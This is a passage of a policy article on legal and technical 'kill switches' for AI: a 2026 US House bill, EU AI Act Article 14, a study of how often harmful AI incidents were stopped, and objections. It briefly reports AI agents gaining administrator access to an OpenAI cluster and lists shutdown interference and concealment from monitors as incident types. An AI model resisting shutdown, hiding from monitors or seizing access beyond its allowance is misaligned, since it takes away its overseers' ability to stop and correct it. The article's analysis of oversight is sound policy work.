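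The bill by Lieu and Moran would fill part of this gap. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop a model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model, switching off one of its capabilities, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. These steps could prevent the kind of all-or-nothing stop that Anthropic had to make, though enforcing a ban based on nationality would still require data about nationality.

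The bill's "covered incidents" include interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. After such an incident, the department could order a company to act. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, and the government would check. Violating these emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day.

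Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the department must first determine that an incident *has occurred*. The bill also excludes anything that happens within structured testing. The July attack began in a test but harmed an outside company, so lawyers could argue about whether it counts. The model mainly responsible was for internal use only, and the bill covers only companies that offer the technology in question to others. The department could revise these definitions by rule.

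The bill would require a switch but set few requirements for how well it meets the four conditions. It does not require companies to put the switch beyond a model's reach, and it sets no deadline for a stop to take effect. Under the bill, the department would consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure, which bears on the condition of a safe result. The department would also have to publish voluntary standards within 180 days, which could add more detail.

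Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill in 2026 (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), but it was still in committee in late November. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. The more recent California report covered by Al Bayan makes only non-binding recommendations. Perez found in October that state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose but create no powers to interrupt a running system.

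Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring them to a safe halt. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on what it is used for, such as selecting job applicants. The article does not specify how quickly the system must stop, or what should happen if it evades the button. A stop button on one system also does not stop other systems to which it has passed work.

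### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez tried to find out how often people have stopped AI systems that were causing harm. The study began with about 1,400 reported incidents and kept 1,213. Two language models from different companies independently classified each one, following rules Perez fixed in advance. They found no stop in roughly 80% of the incidents.

Perez examined what was missing when a stop had been possible but nobody made one. It was mostly legal authority or an institution able to act for informational, economic and social harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and AI agents. A law that only lets officials order a stop would therefore do little about many incidents involving agents, and better switches would do little about many of the others.

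The 80% figure is not a failure rate for stops, because successful early stops may prevent an incident from being reported and so be missing from the data. Some incidents were also over before anyone could have stopped them, and a report may leave out a stop that did happen. Using two models and fixed rules reduces arbitrary judgements, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. The findings on what was missing are less certain than the count of stops, because they depend on judging whether a stop that never happened would have been possible.

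### Objections to a legal kill switch

Governments might misuse this power. The Fable 5 directive took a product away from its users without a published reason, and Anthropic believes the same standard would halt nearly all new frontier models. It still accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it follows a transparent and fair process set out in law. The kill switch bill offers some protection by letting a company ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and later go to court. The order would stay in force after a request to the department, and the request would fail if it went unanswered for five days. This is hard on a company that has done nothing wrong, but suspending the order during an appeal would defeat its purpose in a real emergency.

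Other countries have a further reason to object, because a foreign government can switch off models their services depend on. A paper announced by the University of Surrey calls this the "foreign kill switch". It recommends that mid-sized countries run frontier models locally, negotiate guarantees of access between governments, and list loss of access as a national risk. Running a model locally protects a country from a foreign shutdown order, but it can also put the model beyond its developer's reach in an emergency, so the country would need its own stop control.

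An attacker who stole the credentials for a global stop could also cut off every customer at once, and one who took over a chip licensing authority could disable whole data centres. A company can require two people to approve a stop, but this delays real ones. It could instead let one person pause a system and require several to restart it, which keeps the emergency stop fast but makes false stops easier. In the July incident, the agents obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own clusters, so a stop control that the same administrator account could change would not have been safe from them.

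The most practical objection is that some services need the model to keep working. The obvious solution is a backup, which the bill would have the department consider requiring. After being locked out during its investigation, Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines. Perez also calls for fallbacks that do not use AI. How much a backup helps depends on what the order covers. In June, Anthropic's customers could switch to its older models, but an order against all of the company's models would have removed those too.
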